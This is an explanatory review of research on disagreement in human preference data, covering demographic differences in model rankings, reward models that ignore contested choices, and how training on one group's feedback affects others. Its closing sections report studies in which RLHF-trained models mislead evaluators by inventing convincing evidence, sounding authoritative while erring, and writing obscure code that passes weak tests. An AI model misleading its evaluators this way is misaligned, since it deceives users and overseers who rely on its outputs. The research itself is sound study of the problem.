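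The main example is Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral. It ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among people aged 55 or over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people, ranking first with them in both countries.

Older people also declared more ties than the youngest group (12.5% compared with 9.7%). This difference hardly affects win rates, though the researchers describe it as a 29% rise in indecisiveness. If a model wins 60% of untied comparisons, counting each tie as half a win gives it a win rate of 59.0% at the lower tie rate and 58.8% at the higher one.

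The age difference may partly reflect different topics rather than different tastes. Participants chose what to ask about, so older and younger people may have judged the models on different tasks. In that case, the two groups might agree if they read the same answers. Prolific plans further studies of how topics and task difficulty interact with demographic differences. Having each age group judge a sample of the other's conversations would also test this.

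The formula also adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it has no term for tastes found only in a particular combination, such as among older supporters of one political party. In the researchers' analysis of tie rates, such combinations accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation between subgroups. Some subgroups were tiny (only 26 comparisons came from Black supporters of Reform UK), so part of that share is probably due to chance.

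### Why changes of rank exaggerate disagreement

A rank records only the order of the models, so if ten models have almost the same score, a slight difference in taste can move one of them from the top of the ten to the bottom. This could easily have happened in HUMAINE, where the models just below the top two, including Magistral Medium, had closely overlapping uncertainty intervals, and many models further down were statistically indistinguishable.

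Petrova and colleagues report ranks for each group, but not the scores that would show how much the groups disagreed. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the company's own account of the first results, concludes that demographic differences were "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". The public leaderboard lists the gap between each model's best and worst groups, but Prolific warns that this gap may be small even where the leaderboard names a worst group.

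As a hypothetical example of what a shift of 2.8 places might mean, suppose the scores of 28 models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Near the middle, neighbouring models are only about 0.045 points apart, so a shift of 2.8 places is about 0.13 points. That would raise a model's win rate from 50% to 53%. If the standard deviation were 1 point, the same shift would raise it to 56%. Neither difference means that age groups want very different models, though either could matter to a company choosing between two products.

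Magistral Medium's fall from second to tenth in the UK would be harder to dismiss. Models near the top of a bell curve are further apart, so with a standard deviation of 0.5 points the fall would be about 0.6 points, enough to lower its win rate against an average model from 69% to 55%. The real drop was probably smaller, because the scores just below the top two were close together. Petrova and colleagues also chose this case as an illustration, and the most striking of many possible cases is usually partly due to chance.

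Sampling error also moves ranks. Each stratum made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in roughly 130 to 190 of them. A model's win rate within one stratum therefore has an error of about 4 percentage points, enough to move it three or four places near the middle of the narrower bell curve. Estimating all the groups together reduces this error. Sampling error affects the age, politics and ethnicity groups alike, so it can't easily explain why age moved ranks about twice as far as politics or ethnicity did. This makes the evidence that age matters stronger than the evidence for any one model's rank in a particular group.

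The ranking for trust and safety is especially fragile, because 65% of those judgements were ties. In Prolific's first results, xAI's Grok 3 had a narrow lead on trust. In the later paper, which included one more model and more data, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, although Prolific had recruited from the same kinds of people throughout.

Percentages based on ranks can mislead in the same way. VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* reports that Google's newer model scored 69% for trust in a later round, up from its predecessor's 16%. These figures measure how often each model ranked first for trust, not how many people trusted it. A model with a tiny lead can rank first very often if the measurement is precise enough.

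### Most disagreement is within groups

Groups with similar averages can still be divided internally, as InstructGPT's labellers were. Suppose 55% of younger people and 60% of older people prefer model A to model B, and everyone chooses independently. A younger and an older person will then disagree 49% of the time, two younger people 49.5% of the time, and two older people 48% of the time. Knowing someone's age would barely help predict their choice, and a panel with a perfect mix of ages would still be divided.

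*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) studied disagreement between individuals in two datasets where several labellers judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as contested if labellers chose opposite answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one labeller who strongly preferred it.

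The researchers read samples of the contested pairs to find out why people disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Layout contributed to 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous request to 20% and 22%. Factual or other errors, which some labellers may have missed, contributed to only 14% and 24%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The causes they found are plausible, but they inferred them from the answers. They did not ask the labellers to judge the same pairs again, so they couldn't rule out random choices between closely matched answers. When three of the researchers classified the same examples separately, their agreement was only moderate (0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

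Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for lasting individual tastes in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They automatically extracted the features on which answers in preference data differ, and found that giving each labeller separate weights on the subjective features improved predictions of their choices. This would be hard to explain if the labellers differed only through random error.

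### Reward models treat contested choices as settled

A reward model could reflect disagreement by giving the two answers similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by trying to identify the strongly contested pairs from the size of the score difference. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller difference than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. Guessing at random would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a useful signal would give one well above that.

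The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. They included two large public models and several that the researchers trained, some on every individual label and some on majority votes. None gave contested pairs noticeably smaller reward differences than the rest. This was true even of the models trained on every label, which should have had an advantage because their training data included the dissenting choices. Most pairs have only a few labels, however, and the model has to learn from the text alone which kinds of answer divide people.

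An AI judge using the ArenaHard benchmark's instructions behaved similarly. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed on the better answer and 76.0% of those that strongly divided them. It did so less often only when people had agreed that the answers were equally good (42.6%).

This matters for training because the policy receives as much reward for an answer that only a majority prefers as for one that everyone prefers. If labellers are split 60:40 in favour of long answers and the reward model scores them as if the split were 80:20, training pushes the policy towards long answers more strongly than the labellers' choices justify.

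Part of the problem is the reward model's design. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained another reward model to predict a range of likely scores for each answer instead of a single number. On MultiPref, this raised the AUROC for detecting divisive answers from 0.46 to 0.62, and the model predicted individual choices as accurately as the ordinary version, at about 66%. An AUROC of 0.62 is still a weak signal, but it shows that the text of the answers gives some clue to which ones will divide people.

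### Can reward models predict what one user wants?

Standard reward models still score an answer without knowing who asked for it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests how much this matters. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, on arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each comes with a short list of things the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the list and one that avoided it, and a reward model had to pick the first.

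Ma and colleagues report that the best reward models peak at 75.94%, which is Gemini 3 Flash's score on lifestyle questions and the highest score in any one subject. The model scored 72.36% on arts and 75.51% on society, and averaged 74.8% over all the questions. Gemini 3 Flash, the top scorer, had also written the answers.

Most of the tests withheld the user's history, so these scores mainly measure how closely a general idea of a good answer matches one person's wishes. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time when given both the history and the user's list. Simply adding users' histories to the input made the reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to infer the list from the history worked better, and was often more accurate than using no history.

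The answers also differed in helpfulness and style, not just in how well they fit the user's wishes. Ma and colleagues had people rate the answers from 1 to 5 to confirm that both were good by general standards. On society questions, the preferred answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the others 4.30, so a reward model could sometimes have picked correctly by choosing the more helpful answer. Simple classifiers using only features of style, such as the frequency of common words, were right 61% to 65% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so style may account for part of the reward models' success, though the researchers take this result as evidence that style is not enough to solve the test.

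Five annotators, rather than the 2,830 users themselves, checked how well each answer matched the user's list, and they may have valued the items differently from the person who asked. The benchmark is good evidence that general reward models miss many individual requirements. But it doesn't measure how often real users disagree, because its designers built a disagreement with the user's wishes into every pair.

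### Preferences that the choices leave out

All these measurements depend on which answers people could choose from. One grieving person might want a reply that draws on their faith, while another might want a secular one. If a model generates two secular replies, both people must pick one of them, and the data won't show that they wanted different things.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied this for Community Alignment, a preference dataset that Meta released in 2025. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, with four possible answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The researchers prepared the other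 three so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced between them.

Most of the requests tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One contrast sets secular and rational values against traditional and religious ones. The other sets self-expression against "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. The researchers scored each chosen answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on its contrast and averaged each person's scores, excluding cases where the person chose the ordinary Llama answer.

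In every country, people's averages clustered around the balanced position but spread widely in all directions. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to score their values. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both contrasts. Models leaned the same way but less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

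Part of the spread among people is noise. If the two contrasts had equal numbers of requests, each person answered only about seven on each, and someone choosing at random among the three prepared answers would often end up 0.15 or more from the centre. Noise doesn't explain why the models were all on the same side of the centre. The 41% also doesn't mean that the other 59% would dislike the models' answers, since people with more traditional values may be happy with a secular packing list.

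The similarity of the models' answers limits what labellers can express. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer reflecting traditional values and 30% contained one reflecting survival values. Hiring more labellers with traditional values would not help if none of the answers they saw reflected those values.

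Asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised these shares to 60% and 53%. The researchers then tried to train models towards each of the four kinds of value using several standard methods. All the methods worked much better with these varied answers than with ordinary samples, even samples from 21 different models. The researchers used the same prompting approach to collect Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons.

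High agreement in a preference dataset can therefore mean that people have similar preferences, or that the answers didn't differ in ways people would disagree about. The survey has the opposite limitation, because the researchers chose answers to bring out differences in values. It shows that people's preferences vary widely, but not how often two groups would disagree about two existing products.

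### Large gains and narrow leads

These differences between people are less likely to change the result of an evaluation when the winning model is far ahead. Suppose a model leads by $d$ points among its labellers, and its lead is $\delta$ points smaller in another group. Its win rate in that group is $\sigma(d - \delta)$, so the group prefers the other model only if $\delta$ is greater than $d$.

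The table applies this to three comparisons described earlier. The starting win rates are real, and the values of $\delta$ are invented.

| Comparison | Original raters' win rate (lead) | Win rate if δ = 0.3 | Win rate if δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 | 85% (1.73) | 81% | 76% |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% (0.90) | 65% | 57% |
| Frick and colleagues' best Llama copy against the original | 55% (0.22) | 48% | 41% |

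A 0.3-point difference in taste is enough to reverse the result for the Llama copy. Reversing InstructGPT's win over unprompted GPT-3 would take a difference of more than 1.73 points, which is unlikely because GPT-3 so often failed to do what the user asked.

The value of $\delta$ varies between pairs of models, depending on how much they differ in qualities that people disagree about. A model that wins mostly through longer answers or a warmer tone could have a large lead among labellers and still lose in other groups, because people disagree about whether those changes are improvements. A narrow lead that comes from fewer factual errors could hold in every group. A developer therefore needs to know what produced a lead as well as its size.

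Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear overall winner in HUMAINE, yet Magistral Medium ranked above it among Americans aged 18 to 34. VentureBeat reports that Gemini 3 Pro later did consistently well across all 22 HUMAINE groups, although it lost to a DeepSeek model on communication style.

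## What happens to other groups when a model is trained on one group's preferences?

A developer that trains a medical assistant on doctors' preferences could use three checks to study the effect on patients. It could test whether the reward model trained on doctors' preferences also predicts which answers patients choose, compare the assistant's behaviour with that of one trained on patients' preferences, or ask patients whether they prefer the trained assistant to the old one. These checks measure prediction, behaviour and approval, and their results can differ.

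As in the earlier hedging example, the doctors' reward model could predict most of the patients' choices between old answers, yet training could produce an assistant that the patients dislike. Training could also change the assistant's behaviour in ways that patients neither notice nor mind. Researchers can test prediction on choices they already have and measure behaviour with a program that scores answers. Approval is harder to measure because patients have to judge the trained assistant themselves.

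### How much of one group's gain reaches another

Call the doctors group A and the patients group B, with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$. The developer trains on $r_A$ and subtracts the usual penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model. For each prompt, the policy that best balances the two multiplies the starting model's probability for every answer by $e^{r_A/\beta}$:

$$\pi_A(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r_A(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

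Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation from the same solution. Group B's average reward under the new policy is

$$E_A[r_B] = \frac{E_{\text{start}}\big[r_B\, e^{r_A/\beta}\big]}{E_{\text{start}}\big[e^{r_A/\beta}\big]}$$

where $E_{\text{start}}$ is an average over the starting model's answers. If $r_A/\beta$ is small, $e^{r_A/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r_A/\beta$. Substituting this and ignoring terms in $1/\beta^2$ leaves

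$$E_A[r_B] - E_{\text{start}}[r_B] \approx \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{start}}(r_A, r_B)}{\beta}$$

The covariance is positive if answers that score above average with A also tend to score above average with B. The formula is exact for any $\beta$ if the rewards are jointly normal, meaning that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Otherwise it is an approximation that is most accurate when the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

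Group A's own gain is the variance of $r_A$ divided by $\beta$, since the covariance of a reward with itself is its variance. The share of A's gain that reaches B is therefore

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(r_A, r_B)}{\text{Var}(r_A)} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are their standard deviations. If the standard deviations are equal, the share is simply the correlation. The table assumes this and sets A's gain at one point. Its last column gives the share of pairs of starting answers that both groups would put in the same order, which is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$ for normal rewards.

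| Correlation between the groups' rewards | A's gain | B's gain | Pairs that both groups put in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 44% |

B receives 80% of A's gain if the correlation is 0.8, but is worse off than before training if it is −0.2, even though the groups then agree on about 44% of pairs. How well a reward model predicts B's choices is therefore a rough guide to how much B gains. If a reward model captured A's preferences perfectly and ranked 60% of pairs as B does, the correlation would be about 0.31, and B would receive less than a third of A's gain. Real choices also contain random errors, which make the groups look less alike than they are.

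The formula relates B's gain to the split between shared and pool-specific gains. If A's reward is a shared part plus an unrelated part that B doesn't care about, the covariance between A's and B's rewards is the variance of the shared part. If the shared part accounts for 80% of the variance in A's reward, B receives 80% of A's gain. If B has the opposite taste on the remaining 20%, that part of A's gain lowers B's reward, and B receives only 60%.

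The covariance compares answers to the same prompt, and the overall gain is an average over prompts, so it can hide serious disagreements on some of them. Suppose groups A and B have identical preferences on 90% of prompts and opposite preferences on the other 10%. B receives 80% of A's gain overall, but on one prompt in ten, B loses as much as A gains.

### Why a good start can end badly

The covariance can change during training because the policy starts to write answers that the starting model rarely wrote. For example, let $t$ be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations above the starting model's average. Group A always prefers longer answers, and its reward is $0.5t$. Group B prefers longer answers only up to 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and its reward is $0.5t - 0.1t^2$.

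The two rewards have a correlation of 0.96 among the starting model's answers because very long answers are rare. The approximate formula predicts that B will gain exactly as much as A. If length follows a bell curve, the actual gains are as follows.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Average length after training | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 standard deviation longer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 standard deviations longer | 1.25 | 0.63 |
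| 0.1 | 5 standard deviations longer | 2.5 | 0 |

As the penalty weakens, A's gain keeps growing, while B's rises, peaks and then falls to zero. With an even weaker penalty, B would prefer the untrained model. A developer who measured the correlation only before training would have had almost no warning. They could have found the problem by measuring it again on the trained policy's answers, because the correlation would have become negative once the average length had risen by more than 2.5 standard deviations.

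Adding some of B's choices to the training data can prevent such losses. Suppose the two groups' rewards have a correlation of −0.2, as before, and the reward model learns an average of them, weighted by how many labels each group supplies. If B supplies a tenth of the labels, A gains 0.88 points and B loses 0.08. B breaks even once it supplies a sixth. With equal shares, each group gains 0.4 points, which is less than half of what A gains from training on its labels alone. If the groups are equally large, their average gain is 0.4 points whatever the mix, so the average can't show whether both groups gained or only one.

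### Predicting the judgements of unfamiliar groups

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model predicted the judgments of groups missing from its training data. They used D3CODE, a dataset in which people from 21 countries judged whether texts were offensive. Their model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, received a text and a rater's demographic profile. It estimated how a broad population would judge the text and whether the rater's group would differ, then predicted the rater's answer.

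The researchers left one group out of training for each of five traits: people from Oceania, people from Brazil, people aged 50 or over, people whose gender was listed as "Other", and one of ten levels of socio-economic status. They compared the model's predictions for these groups with its predictions for groups it was trained on. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on offensive and inoffensive cases, so guessing would give 50%.

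| What the model predicted | Measure | Familiar groups | Unfamiliar groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Balanced accuracy | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| A group's overall verdict | Balanced accuracy | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Share of raters offended by a text | Mean squared error | 0.070 | 0.122 |
| Ranking of texts by that share | Rank correlation | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The model was no less accurate about individuals from groups left out of training, but it was barely better than guessing about anyone, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Its estimates of the share of raters who would take offence did get worse, with the typical error rising from about 26 percentage points to 35. Some of this increase may be noise, because the groups left out probably had fewer raters per text, and an average over fewer raters is less stable.

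Wang and colleagues also found that demographic traits are weak predictors of an individual's judgements. In their three datasets, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. But small group differences are easier to see in averages, because individual differences cancel out. Across the models they trained, reasoning about raters' profiles slightly reduced accuracy on individuals but cut the error in population estimates from 0.120 to 0.075.

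A policy also learns from an average, so small group differences can matter in preference training. But the study concerns judgements of offensiveness, and its test on unfamiliar groups covers one model and one dataset. That test provides evidence about prediction, but not about whether people in those groups would approve of a model trained without them.

### Changes in the trained model's behaviour

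In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' feedback and compared the models' behavior. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. All the groups rated answers from the same pool of 1,761, written in response to prompts about gender, so differences in topic can't explain differences in their ratings.

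The groups rated the answers differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. These figures are odds ratios, and the ratings themselves differed by less, although Ali and colleagues describe the ratings as 18% lower or 44% higher. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

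The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train separate versions of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. They controlled for the amount of data by using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison, but this limited how much data they could use. The study's 138 Black participants rated five answers each, so each group in the ethnic comparison had at most about 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

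| Versions compared | Quality | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on liberals' ratings, minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Trained on White participants' ratings, minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Trained on women's ratings, minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

GPT-4o-mini scored each answer as emotionally aware or not, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred. It scored toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. All three differences were statistically significant, and Ali and colleagues report that they were consistent across the seven models.

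Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the versions trained on women's and men's ratings. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised that score by 0.083, less than twice the gaps between political or ethnic groups. Relative to the total effect of training, the choice of group may therefore matter more for emotional awareness than for toxicity. This comparison is rough because the versions trained on one group's ratings had less training data.

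The study is good evidence that the choice of labellers changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show which groups were better off. GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect a standard of emotional awareness closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. If so, the version trained on liberals' ratings would score higher even if each group preferred its own version. Two human experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with 85% of them on average, but this doesn't show that conservatives or Black participants would have agreed too. Measuring approval would require both groups to judge both versions.

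The results also show a gain carrying over from one quality to another, rather than between groups. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, about four fifths of the rise from training on emotional awareness itself. We would expect this from the covariance formula if less toxic answers also tend to be more emotionally aware.

### Training on a country's average answers

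A group's average can also describe the people within it poorly. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models towards Germany and Mexico, using each country's typical answers to World Values Survey questions. They then had the models answer four other questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, as people from up to 687 demographic groups.

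The main score combines three measures. Accuracy is how close the model's answers are to each group's real answers. Adaptability is whether the model's answers differ between groups by the right amount, and structure is whether they differ between the right groups. The score is the cube root of the product of the three, so a model can't make up for a very low value on one measure with high values on the others.

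On average, the score fell by 0.024 after German fine-tuning and by 0.014 after Mexican fine-tuning. For Mexico, the Mexican versions' average answer moved 0.038 closer to the survey average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the combined score still fell by 0.010. Fine-tuning made the models more like the average Mexican respondent but no better at representing the differences among Mexicans.

The falls in the combined score are too small to show that fine-tuning did harm. The median for structure across all models and questions was about 0.06, and at values that low, a tiny change in structure has a large effect on the combined score. If accuracy is 0.83 and adaptability is 0.5, a drop in structure from 0.06 to 0.05 lowers the combined score by 0.017. The more reliable finding is that fine-tuning did not improve the combined score.

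Like Ali and colleagues' main experiment, this one tests the models' behaviour. The training data were survey answers rather than preferences between outputs. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models with survey data but did not ask Germans or Mexicans what they thought of the models, and a Mexican user might not want an assistant that answers as a typical Mexican would.

### Keeping or discarding disagreement

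Developers who train on a mixed group must also decide how to handle disagreements among its members. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of turning toxicity ratings into training data. The label counts in the table are calculated from the size of the dataset and are approximate for unanimous ratings.

| Ratings used | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
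| The average rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| The majority rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But keeping every rating also provided about three times as many labels. They equalised the amount of data when they compared demographic groups, but they don't mention doing so here or report how many training pairs each method produced. The poor result for unanimous ratings is especially hard to interpret, because that method discarded about 85% of the answers.

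Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though it produced one label per answer, just as majority voting did. The number of labels therefore can't fully explain why majority voting did badly. It may also have done badly because each answer had only about three raters, who could choose from five ratings. When all three chose differently, the researchers broke the tie at random, so the "majority" was one person's opinion. This would explain why majority voting did little better than using a single person's rating.

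The experiment supports using all the information in the ratings, but GPT-4o-mini again scored the results. Lower average toxicity doesn't show that raters whom a majority vote would have overruled preferred the model trained with their ratings included.

### Who benefits when one group chooses the model?

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring approval. Raj later used their dataset to study rating habits. Participants chose a topic, read answers from up to four of 21 models and scored each answer. The researchers then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody.

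In each simulation, the researchers drew a sample of people and chose the model with the highest average score from that sample. Some samples contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a group that roughly matched the US or UK census. Others contained 100 people who were all men, all White or all aged 45 or over. The researchers then measured how well the chosen model suited the whole population and people outside the sampled group, using the model's average score and how often people who saw its answer scored that answer highest.

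No training took place here, but a result similar to the covariance formula holds for choosing among the 21 models. If the groups' average scores for these models are jointly normal, choosing A's favourite gives B, on average, $\rho\,\sigma_B/\sigma_A$ times A's gain, the same share as before.

Smaller samples of people were more likely to choose a model that suited the population poorly. People sampled from a single group also tended to choose models that suited those outside the group less well. In the US, for example, men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative samples of the same size. The models chosen by representative samples were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction in the population.

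When 100 White Americans chose the model, the average for the whole population appeared to be higher than when a representative sample of 100 Americans chose, but non-White Americans were worse off. White people make up most of the US sample, so their gain can outweigh everyone else's loss in the average. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would have preferred the all-White sample.

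Part of the advantage of representative samples may come from using the same people's scores both to choose the model and to measure satisfaction with it. If that happened, a representative sample would have included some of the women whose satisfaction was measured, unlike an all-male sample. Measuring satisfaction only among people who had no part in the choice would remove this part of the advantage.

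Kirk and colleagues also found that no model was most people's first choice. In the US, the most popular model was people's first choice 45% of the time when they saw it with three others, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. If the three rivals were equally good, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the most popular model would win about 71% of one-to-one comparisons. Most people may therefore have preferred it to any particular rival.

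PRISM's evidence about approval comes from a choice between finished models, not from training a model on one group's preferences. The participants judged answers to their own questions, many of them on controversial subjects, so differences in topic may explain some of the differences between groups. The data date from late 2023, and the researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer. Training on one group's preferences could also do more harm than selecting even the worst of the 21 models, because it can produce answers that none of them would have given.

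## What can new raters fail to detect?

New raters may approve of a trained model for the same mistaken reasons as the labellers. If both groups trust a confident tone, a policy that has learned to sound confident will please both, even if its answers are no more accurate. Agreement between the groups therefore doesn't show that the preferred answer is better.

In the earlier formula for a model's lead, the shared part $s$ covered everything that people outside the labeller pool also value. It has two components:

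$$s = q + e$$

Here $q$ is what raters would still value after checking the answers, and $e$ is the shared error, which they would no longer value. Suppose training adds 0.2 points to $q$ and 0.6 points to $e$. Labellers and new raters both prefer the new model 69% of the time, so the full gain also appears with held-out raters. People who checked every answer would prefer it only 55% of the time. If training instead added −0.2 to $q$ and 1.0 to $e$, both groups would still prefer the new model 69% of the time, but people who checked would prefer the old one more often than not.

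Hiring more raters does not reduce $e$, and a majority vote can miss more false claims than a single rater would. If each rater has a 30% chance of noticing a false claim, a majority of three will notice it 22% of the time and a majority of nine only 10%. Majority voting helped in Stiennon and colleagues' project because each labeller was right more often than wrong.

### Confident wording and factual errors

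*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. The researchers had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to ask the models to sound either authoritative or cautious, and other instructions to vary how complex the language was. Crowdworkers from Prolific then judged 1,500 outputs. One group rated overall quality, a second marked errors and a third rated how assertive and complex the outputs were. The researchers checked about 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

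| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude refusals. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that switching from cautious to authoritative wording cut errors by two thirds, although the error rate found by the researchers doubled.

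The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 outputs in each style, so chance could explain the rise from 12.5% to 24.6%, but not the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for the authoritative answers. However, the researchers knew what they were testing and call their own ratings "not strictly" unbiased. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so a reminder to check was not enough.

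Perceived assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, which a separate group had rated. Hosking and colleagues note that either could cause the other, since good answers may sound more assured. Cautious models also refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, which users have good reason to dislike. Still, the people who rated quality and the people who looked for errors were separate groups, and both favoured assertive answers.

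Asking raters about accuracy separately from quality helps only partly. In an earlier experiment, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The mismatch shouldn't have affected whether the answer's claims were true, but crowdworkers marked such answers as factually wrong more often. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence how they judged the details. Factual errors also lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did.

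The study offers only weak evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. But the two models differed in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

### Judging answers against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgements with known correct answers before and after training, using two tasks. In the first, a small Llama 2 model answered a two-option question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the second, a small DeepSeek model wrote a program to solve a problem, and an average of 34 automatic tests determined whether it worked.

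The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated programmers in a pilot study, who had written two or three simple tests per program.

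Thirty-five people from Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers about passages. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. The Upwork raters had three minutes per answer and the students had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. Neither group knew which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
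|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators had supplied none of the training preferences, so they were held-out raters, and their approval alone would have suggested that training had worked. Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after RLHF.

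The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. The evaluators weren't making less effort, since they spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds compared with 540).

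These results are now weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

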